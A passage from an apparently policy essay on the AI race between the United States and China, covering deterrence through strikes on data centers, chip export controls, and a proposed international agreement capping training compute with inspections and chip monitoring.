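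The strikes weaken one objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney argued that its threats would be hard to believe because the world regarded AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that norms would adapt as officials grasped the danger of superintelligence. Ordinary wartime targeting, rather than concern about superintelligence, has begun to shift those norms. An attack is now easier to imagine, but it is no more likely to stay limited to one building.

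### Do chip controls and secrecy feed the rivalry?

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Clancy and Naugle include a version of this in their model of AI competition, in which each country adds chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. If countries start to judge themselves by their power relative to a rival's, an arms race may follow in which each also tries to degrade the other's supplies. American chip controls fit this pattern, since they widen the gap that Beijing fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The leading country could also be the one that attacks. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider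 wars to secure the advantages of advanced AI as well as wars to deny them to a rival.

So far China has responded more mildly than these arguments suggest. In four years of chip controls, it has mainly restricted mineral exports, failed to stop chip smuggling and supported Huawei. No public evidence shows that it has sabotaged an American training cluster. The controls have clearly worsened relations, but few officials on either side may yet believe that a decisive lead is close. That could change quickly, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) predicts that the race will intensify as artificial general intelligence gets closer.

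Others argue that countries can't agree to limit AI development unless someone controls the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out what a deal led by the United States and China would need. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

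These limits are severe. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times what the ban would allow, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the allowed amount. Sixteen H100s would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ operations even at the generous peak speed used earlier, and perhaps two years at a realistic speed, so someone hiding a few such groups of chips could cheat only slowly.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing such a deal into three tasks: controlling what monitored chips do, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two feasible. Operators can cut the power to a monitored building if nothing else works, and the chokepoints that make the chip supply vulnerable would also let governments track or halt production. Finding hidden chips fails first as dangerous models need less computing power.

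Security against theft would also matter. If two countries agree to stop at a certain level, each still holds models that a third could steal, and neither will pause for long if a thief can overtake it. But some protective measures make inspection harder. Inspectors have more to watch when a cluster is spread over ten sites instead of one, and the most secure enclaves admit almost nobody. Inspectors could start by counting chips and by measuring power use and network traffic from outside the enclave, which reveals much less than access to the weights. A government could offer this kind of inspection now, while it hardens its clusters, to show rivals that it isn't secretly racing to build superintelligence.

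Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. Threats would also remain, because the plan includes disrupting a forbidden project if sanctions and other pressure fail. Like MIRI, which wants red lines at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, they would move the confrontation to an earlier stage, when violations are easier to see and there is more time to talk.

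Better algorithms would slowly undermine the limits. If efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier, then a little over a year into the agreement a developer could match R1 without breaking the ban. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which provide much weaker evidence than a count of chips.
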